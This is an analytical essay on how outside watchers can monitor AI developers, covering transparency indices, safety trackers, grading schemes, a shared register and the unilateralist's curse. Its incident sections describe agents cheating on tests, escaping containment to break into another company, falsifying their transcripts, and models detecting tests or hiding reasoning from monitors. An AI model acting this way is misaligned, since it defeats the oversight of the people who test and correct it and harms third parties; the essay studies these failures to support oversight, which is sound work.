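Companies also choose what to leave out. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) describes an index that researchers at Stanford and other universities compiled to measure how much developers disclose about their main models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from new criteria and newly added companies, but the researchers also found that developers were disclosing less about their training data and computing power. This makes a design harder to judge, because a neural network acquires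 its goals in training. IBM scored 95 because it explains its models thoroughly, but a thoroughly explained model can still be dangerous.

### Tests of a released model

A test measures how often one model does one thing in one set of situations. In December 2026, the AI safety start-up Gray Swan launched a public tracker that covers 17 such tests. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios designed to tempt models to cheat, compared with 4.1% for two of Anthropic's models and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another test measured how easily an attacker could take control of a model by hiding instructions in a web page or document it was reading. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for an open-weight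 model from Nvidia.

One Google model therefore had the best result on one test, while a different Google model had one of the worst on the other. A watcher can't safely predict how one of a company's models will behave from tests of another, and predictions based on the company's reputation are even less reliable.

This matters most for models that outsiders never see. The 0.8% figure is good news for people who use GPT-6.2 Astra. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mostly on a research model from the same company, and they cheated persistently. Someone who tests only public models has to assume that the private ones are similar.

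With open weights, testers can run the model as often as they like, look at its internal numbers and retrain it to see how easily its safeguards can be removed. Gray Swan found that open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. Other people can also retrain the model, so a good test result for the original doesn't guarantee that altered copies would do as well.

Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls what it publishes. It has also developed 12 new tests with Nvidia, which could be a conflict of interest. But Nvidia's model came last on one test, which suggests that Nvidia didn't get special treatment on that test.

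### Agreed access to an unreleased model

If a builder cooperates, outsiders can test a model before its release, perhaps with the usual safeguards off and its reasoning visible. They can then learn what the model is able to do, including things the safeguards would block in the public version. They may also find problems while these are easier for the builder to fix.

The permanent evaluators that Amodei proposed would go further. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*, from October 2026, reports that Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis also endorsed the plan. It still describes what the evaluators would do "if they are appointed".

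Evaluators have to trust that the company is showing them every model that matters. An evaluation scheme covering only future products would have missed the research model behind the Hugging Face attack. The Future of Life Institute had advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model internally before staff used it widely. A watcher without access can at least ask the evaluators two questions: who chose the models they tested, and were they free to publish a bad result?

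### Investigation after an incident

An incident provides evidence that no responsible tester would produce on purpose, such as what hundreds of agents do when let loose on a real company. It also gives the builder a reason to let outsiders investigate, because people are less likely to believe the builder's own account.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the six days they spent at OpenAI's offices studying the attack on Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist.

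#### The terms

On 29 July 2026 the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six were which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid it, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test the agents were taking had encouraged them to misbehave.

The agreement left out several things that are important for judging the design. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern. They also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its plans for fixing them. The period they covered ended on 13 July, before agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems.

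METR and Redwood took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its model GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the data, and they estimate they used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except a general description of the scope and terms. For commercial reasons, it limited the report to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. It also removed some details of how the research model was trained and used.

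The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. This is a useful safeguard because, although OpenAI could remove an important fact, the investigators could still tell readers that it had done so.

#### The data

The original plan was a single two-day visit. The investigators started that visit with about 80 transcripts (records of what an agent thought and did) and part of the agents' message board. By the end they had about 285 transcripts and the full board of 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. They still couldn't draw confident conclusions, because they didn't know what OpenAI had left out of its selection.

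On a second visit, they took messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. The 285 transcripts turned out to cover only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then invited them back a third time and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had, bringing the total to about 1,300.

The investigators repeated their check with 100 random messages and traced 99 to an agent in the new collection. With one miss in 100, the true share of messages from missing agents could be as high as about 5%, but is unlikely to be much higher. The check resembles the earlier comparison of two lists of projects, and because of it the investigators didn't have to take OpenAI's word that the data was complete.

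The investigators had planned to stop after two days, but the extra visits changed their findings. On the third visit, they learned that "PHASEONE", which they had thought was a stage of some project, was the name of an agent. They also discovered that agents had falsified parts of their own records.

#### The findings

The research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. That doesn't prove the research model was more inclined to attack, since the shares also depend on how many copies of each OpenAI launched.

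The agents broke into another company to get information about the test's automatic scorer, because they thought it would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI's scorer didn't read transcripts. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, an automated analysis classified 97 as interested in information about the scorer.

Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back. One vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a private dataset because it considered this manipulation of a real person. In roughly 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

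The test itself contributed to the cheating. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports OpenAI's finding that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among them. The test's creators estimated that 30–40% of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, which would be about 270 to 360. If that is right, and both figures refer to the same set of tasks, models had passed between 70 and 160 tasks that couldn't be solved as intended. OpenAI might then have noticed the cheating by looking at which tasks its models passed.

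#### What the investigators couldn't check

The records themselves are not fully reliable. At least 96 transcripts contained falsified actions, in which the recorded command or result differed from what the computer had actually run or returned. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious experiment. They looked for subtler cases and found none, but they can't rule them out because a good enough forgery would be undetectable.

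The investigators also depended on AI to read the data, since a single transcript could run to millions of words or word fragments. GPT-5.6 Sol produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, with errors that they sometimes took a while to notice. It often accepted an agent's view of events uncritically. It was also one of the two models under investigation, and they couldn't be sure it hadn't misled them. Using another company's model would have been an obvious precaution, but it would have meant giving OpenAI's confidential data to a competitor. Models from different companies could also share blind spots.

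The investigators couldn't run the research model, which OpenAI said it had shut down and encrypted after the attack. They could read what it had done but couldn't change the situation to see whether it would do the same. This makes it hard to tell how much of its behavior came from its design and how much from the circumstances. A less persistent model might have given up on the impossible tasks, and the same model might have behaved well if every task had been possible.

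The investigation didn't cover some of OpenAI's most reassuring claims. The company says the system it now uses to monitor its models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and had agreed not to assess the company's safeguards, so they neither confirm nor dispute this. Someone could test the claim by running the monitor on the saved transcripts, mixed with records of ordinary work to measure how often it raises false alarms.

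### Three sets of criteria

Even with good evidence, a watcher needs criteria for what counts as dangerous. Comparing three sets of criteria shows how much the choice matters.

The simplest method comes from GCRI's surveys of 2017 and 2020. Fitzgerald and colleagues counted a project as engaged with safety if it was trying to make its own AGI safe or said that it supported other people's safety work. They counted it as not engaged if it openly dismissed the subject or had published nothing about it. Most of the 72 projects in 2020 were not active on safety. The method is quick to apply and identifies builders who dismiss the danger, but it doesn't distinguish a project with a hundred safety researchers from one that only expresses support for safety on its website.

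Yudkowsky (2022), in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, published a much more demanding list. Yudkowsky wrote it in November 2017 for a researcher who had asked him what a good project would look like. It needs all six of these:

- **Trustworthy command:** the people who control the project understand how difficult and dangerous it is to align an AGI.
- **Closure:** the project can keep its code and important ideas from spreading.
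- **Operational security:** outsiders can't steal them.
- **Commitment to the common good:** the leaders and staff credibly want a good outcome for everyone, now and in the long run.
- **Alignment mindset:** everyone expects alignment to be extremely hard, and somebody with a deep understanding of it has the final say on technical matters.
- **Resources:** the project has enough money, talent and computing power to stay well ahead of less careful ones.

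He describes several levels for each. On security, a project makes a "token" effort if strangers can't wander through the building. It is "improving" if your little brother couldn't steal the code, and "adequate" if a major government couldn't quietly steal it without unusual effort. An adequate project also runs its AGI on computers with no outside connection.

The *AI Safety Index* is the most systematic of the three. The July 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous abilities to the treatment of whistleblowers. Seven outside experts read the evidence and graded each company in each area, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators. The Future of Life Institute then averaged their grades. The panel included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Robert Trager, co-author of the later race model.

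Most of the evidence was public, with a survey to fill the gaps. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Their low grades are harder to interpret as a result, because the reviewers could credit only the precautions they knew about. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. These scores don't certify that any particular model is safe to use, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out.

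### Scoring OpenAI

OpenAI is a good company to compare them on because it was already well known in 2017 and has since had a major incident. The table gives its results. The Yudkowsky column is a rough attempt to apply his levels to the company in 2026, and others could reasonably score it differently.

| | 2020 survey | Yudkowsky's levels | *AI Safety Index*, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety work | Engaged | Short of adequate | D+ for existential safety |
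| Who is in control | A nonprofit | Token | C for governance and accountability |
| Openness | Notes whether code is public | Token or improving (for secrecy) | B- for information sharing |
| Protection from theft | Not covered | Improving | No separate indicator |
| Resources | One of the four largest projects | Improving | Not graded |
| Overall | No overall score | Inadequate | C |

OpenAI counts as engaged under the survey's definition because it was doing safety research. Yudkowsky in 2017 called the same kind of work significantly better than DeepMind's, but thought none of it would apply to a serious AGI. Both judgments could be correct, because the survey's definition concerns whether the company was trying, while Yudkowsky was judging whether it was likely to succeed.

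Yudkowsky's criteria for command are hard to meet. Even the "improving" level requires a contract that gives control of the technology to people who understand alignment rather than to the board. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, a power that the Future of Life Institute wants them to give up. On security, agents that OpenAI meant to keep off the internet got onto it, which suggests that they were not adequately isolated. The company has plenty of resources but falls short of the two-year lead that he considered adequate. The table leaves out his criterion of commitment to the common good because outsiders have little to judge it by except what the leaders say.

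The sharpest disagreement is about openness, but it is smaller than it seems. OpenAI's best grade in the *AI Safety Index* is for sharing information, while Yudkowsky wanted a project to keep its ideas secret because a less careful builder could use them. The index mostly gives credit for disclosing rules, incidents and policies, which would hardly help anyone build an AGI, whereas Yudkowsky was worried about code and technical insights. A company could disclose its failures while keeping its methods secret, and a watcher should probably hope it does.

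For Yudkowsky, one serious weakness is enough to make a project inadequate, whereas the index uses averages, so a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another. Meta, for example, got an F for existential safety but a D+ overall. For a community that cares mainly about catastrophe, the separate grades are more useful than the total. OpenAI and Anthropic both got a D+ for existential safety, even though Anthropic scored 2.66 overall and OpenAI 2.28.

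A small difference in the total score is weak evidence of a difference in safety. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but it missed the 2.3 needed for a C+ by only 0.02.

The July attack makes the grades look less reliable. Using evidence available up to 3 June, the reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it ran a broad set of tests and involved outside testers. Five weeks later, agents escaped from one of its tests and attacked another company. The reviewers had given credit for testing dangerous abilities without finding out whether the tests were safely contained. A new edition could add an indicator for containment, but the next failure may come from something else that nobody thought to grade.

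Yudkowsky's list did better here because it covers isolation directly. But it is a poor tool for ranking builders. In 2017 he thought no project anywhere was good, and a standard that every builder fails can't show which one needs the most attention. The survey's simple distinction is good enough for a first look at dozens of small projects, and the *AI Safety Index* is more useful for comparing the few companies that publish a lot.

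### Models that behave differently when tested

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave well during the test and badly afterwards. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*, a page of news summaries, relays a report by The Decoder that OpenAI has found its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers. A summary of a news story is weak evidence, but it fits what Rendall and colleagues say about earlier models.

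Suppose a model cheats in 8% of ordinary cases, recognises 90% of tests and never cheats when it recognises one. Testers will see it cheat in only 0.8% of cases (10% of 8%), which is also GPT-6.2 Astra's score. Nothing suggests that Astra does this, but the score alone can't rule it out. To correct for the effect, testers would need to know how often the model recognises a test. A model that recognised every test would get a perfect score however badly it behaved elsewhere.

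Bad test results are more reliable evidence than good ones. SC Media UK reported that an AI agent had created fake personas and planted malware during a UK security test. Even if the agent knew it was being tested, the result shows that it could do these things and that its training didn't reliably prevent them. It might still have acted differently if it had believed real people would suffer.

A test can also miss rare behaviour even when the model doesn't recognise it as a test. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models, carried out a test of 122 runs. If an agent misbehaves in 5% of runs, a test of that size is almost certain to catch it. At 1%, the chance falls to 71%. Anthropic's models broke into real systems in about one test run in 23,500, and 122 runs would have only about a 0.5% chance of catching behaviour that rare. Even if none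 of the 122 runs had shown misbehaviour, the true rate could still have been as high as about 2.4%.

Agreed access helps with both problems, because testers can run a model more often and read its reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. The agents in the Hugging Face attack put a lot of effort into falsifying the record of their actions but did not seem to try to disguise their reasoning. This was lucky for Wijk and colleagues, who relied heavily on that reasoning. A later model might disguise its reasoning too, particularly if developers penalise the content of that reasoning during training.

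### Watchers who are also rivals

In 2013, MIRI wanted to build human-level general intelligence itself, so it had an interest in persuading people that other projects were dangerous. A critic accused it of making "baseless insinuations" that its competitors would destroy the world, citing a remark that if Ben Goertzel's company, Novamente, ever succeeded, "we all die".

A defender of MIRI replied that Goertzel was not a special case. AGI would be an extremely powerful weapon and extremely hard to make friendly, the defender said, and the institute had argued this over hundreds of pages. The defender compared the warning to Leo Szilárd's point that a nuclear chain reaction could destroy as well as provide power. The critic agreed that it mattered who built AGI and how, but said that dominant companies in computer operating systems had spread fear about their competitors and held the industry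 back for years.

The reply is a fair defence of MIRI's sincerity. If nobody knows how to make an AGI safe, then Novamente's would be unsafe whoever pointed it out. But the same reasoning applies to every AGI project, so the warning contained no information specific to Novamente. If one project in ten is dangerous and a watcher condemns all ten, a condemned project still has only a one in ten chance of being dangerous. The comparison with Szilárd is also less reassuring than the defender intended, because Szilárd went on to urge his own side to build the bomb.

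Yudkowsky's six dimensions raise the same suspicion. He wrote that getting the alignment mindset right in a new project would essentially depend on trusting him or his colleague Nate Soares, though he didn't entirely rule out a project with the researcher Paul Christiano in charge of the technical work. He may have been right about how few people understood the problem, but an outsider can't distinguish this from partiality, since he and Soares are nearly the only people who pass.

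Watchers can also be too lenient. Wijk and colleagues admit that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. The *AI Safety Index* has a milder problem. One of its indicators is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, so a company can lose credit for refusing to cooperate with its graders.

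It would help if watchers wrote down their criteria before they looked at a builder, then applied them to the builder they liked best as well. If MIRI had published a score for its own plans next to Novamente's, readers could have judged whether it was using the same standard for both. MIRI could also have asked Goertzel to score the two projects. He would have been biased in the opposite direction, so any fault that he and MIRI both found in Novamente would have been worth taking seriously.

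## Dividing the work in a small community

Having two rivals score each other's projects takes at least two people per project. A small community doesn't have enough people to do that for dozens of builders, so it has to choose which projects to follow, who will follow each one and when a second opinion is worth the time. It also shouldn't assign people to work that somebody else already does well.

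### Who already watches

Epoch AI keeps databases of chips, data centres, investment and the computing power used to train models, and runs its own tests of new models. METR measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) explains that most of the tasks behind its original measurements took human contractors eight hours or less. Frontier models could already do many of them, so METR was building longer ones. METR staff also helped write a standard on how much independence and access outside evaluators need.

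Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test leading models, mostly by agreement with the developers. The European Union's AI Office has stronger legal powers. Under the AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks when the training of a general-purpose model passes 10^25 operations, and the office can demand documents and evaluate the model itself. A brain-like system that needed little compute might never reach this threshold. The Commission can also designate a model as risky on other grounds, but someone would first have to bring the model to its attention.

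Audits are a newer source of information. California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to hire any. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an argument by Carly Tryens, writing for the auditing nonprofit AVERI, that rules calling for audits often require security and privacy but give little detail on how to achieve them. She wants policymakers to require deep access for auditors through secure computing environments, so that a company needn't choose between showing them everything and showing them nothing.

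AVERI has audited Google DeepMind, and AVERI's head, Miles Brundage, says it was not paid for the audit. It refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, but accepts free use of models from six companies, including Google DeepMind. Unpaid audits help auditors stay independent but are hard to repeat across an industry. Brundage has suggested that companies could pay into a common fund, which would at least keep an auditor from depending on the company it was auditing.

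The permanent evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 should see more than any of these groups, but only at companies that let them in.

Nearly all of this effort goes into a few large companies and the models they release or agree to share. It leaves out most of the projects that Fitzgerald and colleagues found in 2020. Those projects fell into three main clusters: companies that worked on safety and said they wanted to benefit humanity, academic groups that wanted to advance knowledge, and small private companies with a range of goals. Most of the academic groups and small companies were not active on safety. Some have surely closed since then, but nobody seems to be checking which.

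A community with ten spare people could assign one to read what the existing watchers publish and the other nine to follow start-ups without a product, brain-inspired research, emulation teams and groups that publish in languages other than English. It should probably assign nobody to follow OpenAI's announcements. It could also check whether companies keep old promises, which is dull work that anyone can do from public documents.

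### The cost of not coordinating

Suppose ten watchers each choose one of 20 projects at random, without telling each other. The chance that all ten pass over a particular project is (19/20)^10, or about 60%, so on average they cover

20 × (1 − (19/20)^10) ≈ 8

projects. If they had divided the projects between them, they would have covered ten. This is a modest loss. If agreeing on who does what took more than about a fifth of everyone's time, they might as well choose at random. The loss grows with the size of the group, though, and 20 uncoordinated watchers would cover only about 13 of the 20 projects.

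Real watchers do worse than they would by choosing at random, because they favor famous companies, which are more interesting to read about and draw more attention to a report. Suppose five of the 20 projects are famous, and each watcher has an 80% chance of picking one of those. The ten watchers then cover about six projects, of which only about two are obscure. If Epoch AI, METR and the newspapers already follow the famous five, the group has added only about two projects to the ones being followed. It could have added ten by agreeing beforehand to leave the famous ones alone.

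### When repetition pays

A second watcher on the same project can catch warning signs that the first misses. If two watchers each catch 60% of the signs, and their mistakes are independent, they both miss 16% (0.4 × 0.4) and together catch 84%. A third would raise this to about 94%.

The second watcher therefore adds 24 percentage points, whereas the same person would have added 60 on a project that nobody was following. A second watcher is worth having only where catching a sign matters at least 2.5 times as much as it does on the most important project still without a watcher. For a third, it would have to matter more than six times as much. A few projects may pass that test, but most won't.

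The 84% figure also depends on the watchers having different blind spots. Suppose both always notice the most obvious half of the signs, and each has a 20% chance of noticing any of the others. Each still catches 60% alone, but together they catch only 68%. Two people who read the same newsletters and learned the subject from the same teachers are probably closer to this case, so a neuroscientist and a financial journalist would make a better pair.

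Researchers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, have had a similar problem. At least four of their organisations have studied salt or high blood pressure as a possible cause for charities, and they reached fairly similar conclusions. One researcher admitted that the organisations were terrible at keeping track of each other's work, but thought the duplication had some value. A cause that looks good to groups with different methods probably is good, and a single shallow report that rejects a cause may be wrong. A single note that describes a project as harmless may also be wrong.

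Checking one finding takes fairly little work compared with searching a whole project again, because the checker starts with the evidence. If a watcher concludes that a start-up is hiding a dangerous result, a colleague can read the original papers and look for an innocent explanation in a day or two. That is worth doing before the community warns an official or accuses anyone. A finding that would only change a line in somebody's notes can wait for the next routine review.

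### Why earlier trackers stopped

Coordination needs a shared record, and people have built several records of this general kind. Most of them didn't last long.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, launched its AI Progress Measurement project in 2017. EFF wanted to know which kinds of AI it should start engaging with on legal, political and technical safety grounds, but could not find a good single source for the best results on well-defined tests. In *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, Eckersley and Nasser (2017) collected results on problems such as translation, speech recognition and Atari games. They tagged some problems as solvable by the most capable humans and others as beyond any human organisation. They did much of this by hand, typing in some of the data and copying tables of Atari results out of research papers for a program to read.

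Open Philanthropy's *Electronic Frontier Foundation — Artificial Intelligence Scenarios and Social Impacts* (2016) records a grant of $199,000 for policy work led by Peter Eckersley. The tracker was only part of that work, so it presumably used less than the full amount. According to InfoQ (2017), a news site for programmers, EFF hoped that the project would grow into a self-sustaining community effort, but EFF's notice describes the tracker as active during 2017 and not updated since. SourcePulse's *AI-metrics* shows that 445 people had bookmarked the code, but that interest evidently wasn't enough to keep the tracker up to date. EFF's notice doesn't explain why the updates stopped. According to *Peter Eckersley's homepage*, he went on to become the first director of research at the Partnership on AI, and losing its leader could well have ended the project.

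Impact CoLabs faced the same problem of keeping a shared list going, though it listed projects rather than AI builders. Volunteers in effective altruism set it up and ran it to match people who had spare time with projects that needed help, and to show founders what others were already doing or had tried. It closed in 2022, after the volunteers compared the number of users with the number it would need to take off and decided they were unlikely to get there without a lot more effort and support. Vetting projects and managing volunteers had also proved difficult.

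Another, more instructive reason was that the Centre for Effective Altruism, a much larger organisation, told the team it was considering a similar feature for its own website. By the time it decided against this, the volunteers had lost heart. The larger organisation's vague plan was enough to weaken the small project, and nobody ended up doing the work.

Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch alone and without funding. On the site, he graded the leading companies on what they were doing about extreme risks, and he described the scores and weights as largely judgment calls. He launched it in 2024 and rebuilt it from scratch the following year. In *I made a new safety scorecard*, he also announced a second site about the companies' tests for dangerous abilities, which he believed was roughly the only analysis of its kind. In September 2025, about a year and a half after the launch, he wrote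 on AI Lab Watch that he was no longer maintaining it and might return or hand it to someone else, but gave no reason there. The accompanying newsletter ran for 20 issues, the last from the same month, according to Reletter's *AI Lab Watch*.

GCRI's two surveys of AGI projects were single studies, so they went out of date. The second took seven people about four months. That is about 28 person-months of work, or about eight working days for each of the 72 projects, and less if they worked part-time.

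These cases suggest that starting a tracker is much easier than maintaining one, though they are too few, and the reasons too often unknown, to show what makes a tracker last. EFF's tracker had a grant, a well-known host and an interested public, but it was current for less than a year. The two that have lasted best, at Epoch AI and METR, have paid staff to maintain them. A community that can't pay staff should build a tracker small enough to keep going without them, and should decide at the start who will take over if the person running it leaves.

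### A shared register

The simplest workable arrangement is a shared register with one short entry per project. Each entry has a named owner, who is responsible for knowing what has changed, and a date by which the owner has to look again. It also states beforehand what would justify closer study. An entry for an imaginary start-up might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Project | Six people trying to copy how the brain's cortex learns |
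| Owner | One named person, with a named deputy |
| Last checked | 1 December 2026 |
| Next review | 1 June 2027 |
| What is known | Two papers, one job advertisement, no product |
| Main open question | What the team would use as a reward function |
| Triggers for closer study | Raises more than $50 million; demonstrates a system that learns unfamiliar tasks from little data; a departing employee voices concern |
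| Second reader | None unless a finding would lead to action |

The owner should write the triggers before anything exciting happens. Someone who has followed a team for two years may have grown fond of it, or may want those years to have been worthwhile, and either could affect what they find alarming. If the triggers are written down, a colleague can see that the start-up met one when it raised $60 million, and can ask why nobody has looked more closely.

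Review dates help keep old entries from being mistaken for current ones. If an entry has no date, a reader may take "no product" as current when it is three years old. If an owner misses a review, the register should mark the entry as out of date and the deputy should take over. Swapping owners every couple of years would also help, because the new owner will notice things the old one had stopped seeing. This provides some of the benefit of a second reader with almost no extra work.

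The Impact CoLabs team leaned towards a plain list of project ideas over a detailed wiki that somebody had offered to write, because they were confident they could maintain the list and thought the wiki might well be abandoned. A register of builders should also be easy to maintain, with a few lines for most projects and a long file only for those that have set off a trigger.

Monitoring needn't take many people. Suppose the register has 100 projects and each gets a two-hour review twice a year, for a total of 400 hours. Closer study of ten projects at 60 hours each adds 600 hours, and five second readings at 20 hours each add 100. The total of 1,100 hours is about two-thirds of one person's working year, or less than three weeks each for ten people. This estimate excludes searching for new projects and reminding the other nine people about their reviews. The reminders are the job most likely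 to go undone if nobody is assigned to it, so that should be the first paid role.

One disadvantage of giving a project only one owner is that a bad owner can miss everything. The community could test for this by having someone else review a few random entries each year without seeing the owner's notes. If the reviewer and the owner disagree a lot, the routine reviews are too quick or the owners need help.

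The register shouldn't be fully public. A list of the most promising unknown teams would be useful to investors, thieves and rival governments, and some teams might welcome being on it. But outsiders can offer tips and corrections, as readers of GCRI's first survey did, and a secret register would lose these. A reasonable compromise is to publish the names and basic facts, which are public anyway, and share the judgments and triggers only among the watchers.

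### Deciding what to publish

Eventually a watcher will find something that could do harm if it became known. It might be proof that two builders are equally advanced, which could make both of them hurry, or a clear account of why an obscure team's method works. Watchers will disagree about whether to publish it. If each is free to act alone, the one most in favour of publishing effectively decides for everyone.

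Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that publishing a finding would do more harm than good, and that each of ten watchers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking otherwise. The chance that at least one of them publishes is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

With one watcher it would have been 10%. Nobody in the example is reckless or selfish, and nobody is biased towards publishing.

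In the general model, an action has a true value *V*, which is negative if the action is harmful. Each of *N* people estimates this value with a random error. If *F*(*x*) is the chance that an error is no greater than *x*, one person wrongly judges the action to be good with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*), and at least one of them does so with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*.

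If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1, a single person wrongly judges the value to be positive about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%.

Whether the finding is released depends on the most favourable estimate in the group, which tends to get further from the truth as the group grows. This happens even though the average of ten estimates tends to be closer to the truth than a single estimate. *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the equivalent problem at auctions, where the winner is the bidder who thought the item was worth most and so may well have paid too much.

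One of the historical examples is Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who later resigned from the Manhattan Project. In 1939, he realised that splitting uranium could cause a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He assumed, correctly, that other scientists could discover the same thing, and at first he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the danger of a German bomb outweighed the danger of speaking, and he confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. Bostrom and colleagues point out that one scientist's change of mind was enough to start the project, though they don't claim he was wrong. Rotblat spoke because he was afraid of what a rival might be doing, and the same fear is the reason most likely to tempt someone who monitors AI builders.

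#### Talking it over

The obvious remedy is for the watchers to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This will often settle the matter, because one of them knows something the others don't. But it takes time, it requires them to know who else has the finding, and people can still disagree after hearing all the arguments. The most awkward difficulty is that discussing a dangerous finding spreads it, and may increase the number of people who could publish it.

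The register helps here because usually only the owner and perhaps a second reader will know the details. If each of two people has a 10% chance of wrongly publishing, the chance that at least one of them does is 19%. If all ten watchers can see the details in the shared register, the chance rises to 65%. Sensitive details should therefore stay out of the register, which can just note that the owner is withholding something.

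#### Setting a higher bar

A watcher can also allow for the curse without coordinating with others, by asking how good publication would look if everyone else with the same finding had decided against it. This should make the watcher more cautious, by an amount that depends on how many others there are. In one example, Bostrom and colleagues assume that true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1. With two people, each should then act only if the estimated value is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* builds on this kind of reasoning to argue that the curse mainly affects people who don't allow for it, and not, as is commonly thought, any group of people who can act alone.

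Watchers can use this method without meeting or revealing anything to anyone. But few people can do the calculation in their heads, and the result depends heavily on a guess at how many others know. To bring the group's chance of error in the ten-watcher example down from 65% to 10%, each watcher would have to cut their own from 10% to about 1%. If errors follow a bell curve, a standard that strict would also reduce each watcher's chance of publishing an equally valuable good finding from 90% to about 60%. If ten people have the finding, this hardly matters, because at least one of them will almost certainly meet the standard. But if the watcher is in fact the only person who has it, a good warning has about a 40% chance of never being published.

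#### Letting a group decide

The remaining remedy is for watchers to keep their own opinions but accept somebody else's decision about whether to act. Bostrom and colleagues show that even an arbitrary rule would work, such as letting the tallest person decide. That reduces ten chances of error to one, but the decision then depends on the judgment of one person, who may be biased. Letting each project's owner decide has the same weakness.

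A vote is better. If ten watchers vote and each has a 10% chance of wrongly favouring publication, the chance that at least six do is about 0.015%. But ten people have to see the finding, and a panel of three is nearly as safe for practical purposes. The panel's voting rule makes a big difference. The next table assumes each panel member has an independent 10% chance of misjudging any finding, in either direction.

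| Rule for a panel of three | Chance of publishing a harmful finding | Chance of suppressing a useful one |
|---|---|---|
| Any member may publish | 27% | 0.1% |
| The majority decides | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three must agree | 0.1% | 27% |

Requiring everyone to agree creates the same problem in reverse, because one mistaken objection is enough to block a useful warning. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the veto in the United Nations Security Council. A majority vote is the better rule for watchers whose purpose is to give warnings.

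The members' errors won't be fully independent, particularly if all three belong to the same small community and share its fears. At least one member should come from outside it. The panel also works only if people follow its decisions. Someone who would publish regardless of the result shouldn't get a vote, since the others are giving up some of their freedom to act and that person isn't.

#### The case for acting alone

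Many people who acted alone turned out to be right. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought he shouldn't leak them, so a vote would have kept them secret. Bostrom and colleagues concede that, judging by history, it isn't clear that following their principle would have made things better. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* bases its case against them on this concession.

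They offer three replies. People may better remember the mavericks who succeeded than those who did damage, such as the landowner who released rabbits in Australia in 1859. The vote could also include people who don't have the secret, many of whom might have wanted Ellsberg to release the papers. Finally, people in the past may have been much too obedient, so that the curse happened to correct for this. If so, whether a group needs the principle depends on whether its members already tend to obey or to act alone.

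Watchers of AI builders probably lean towards withholding some findings and publishing others. Those who need a company's cooperation have reason to keep quiet about its failures, as METR's staff admitted they were tempted to do. A panel would make them more reluctant to speak, so a watcher should be free to publish evidence that a company has broken a promise or hidden an accident, once a second reader has checked it. Watchers are tempted to publish news of a startling advance because it brings attention and they may sincerely believe that the world must be told. The panel should review such findings, along with anything that would help someone copy a dangerous method.

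None of this should bind a builder's own employees. Employees who blow the whistle often do so because the others who know the secret would vote to keep it.

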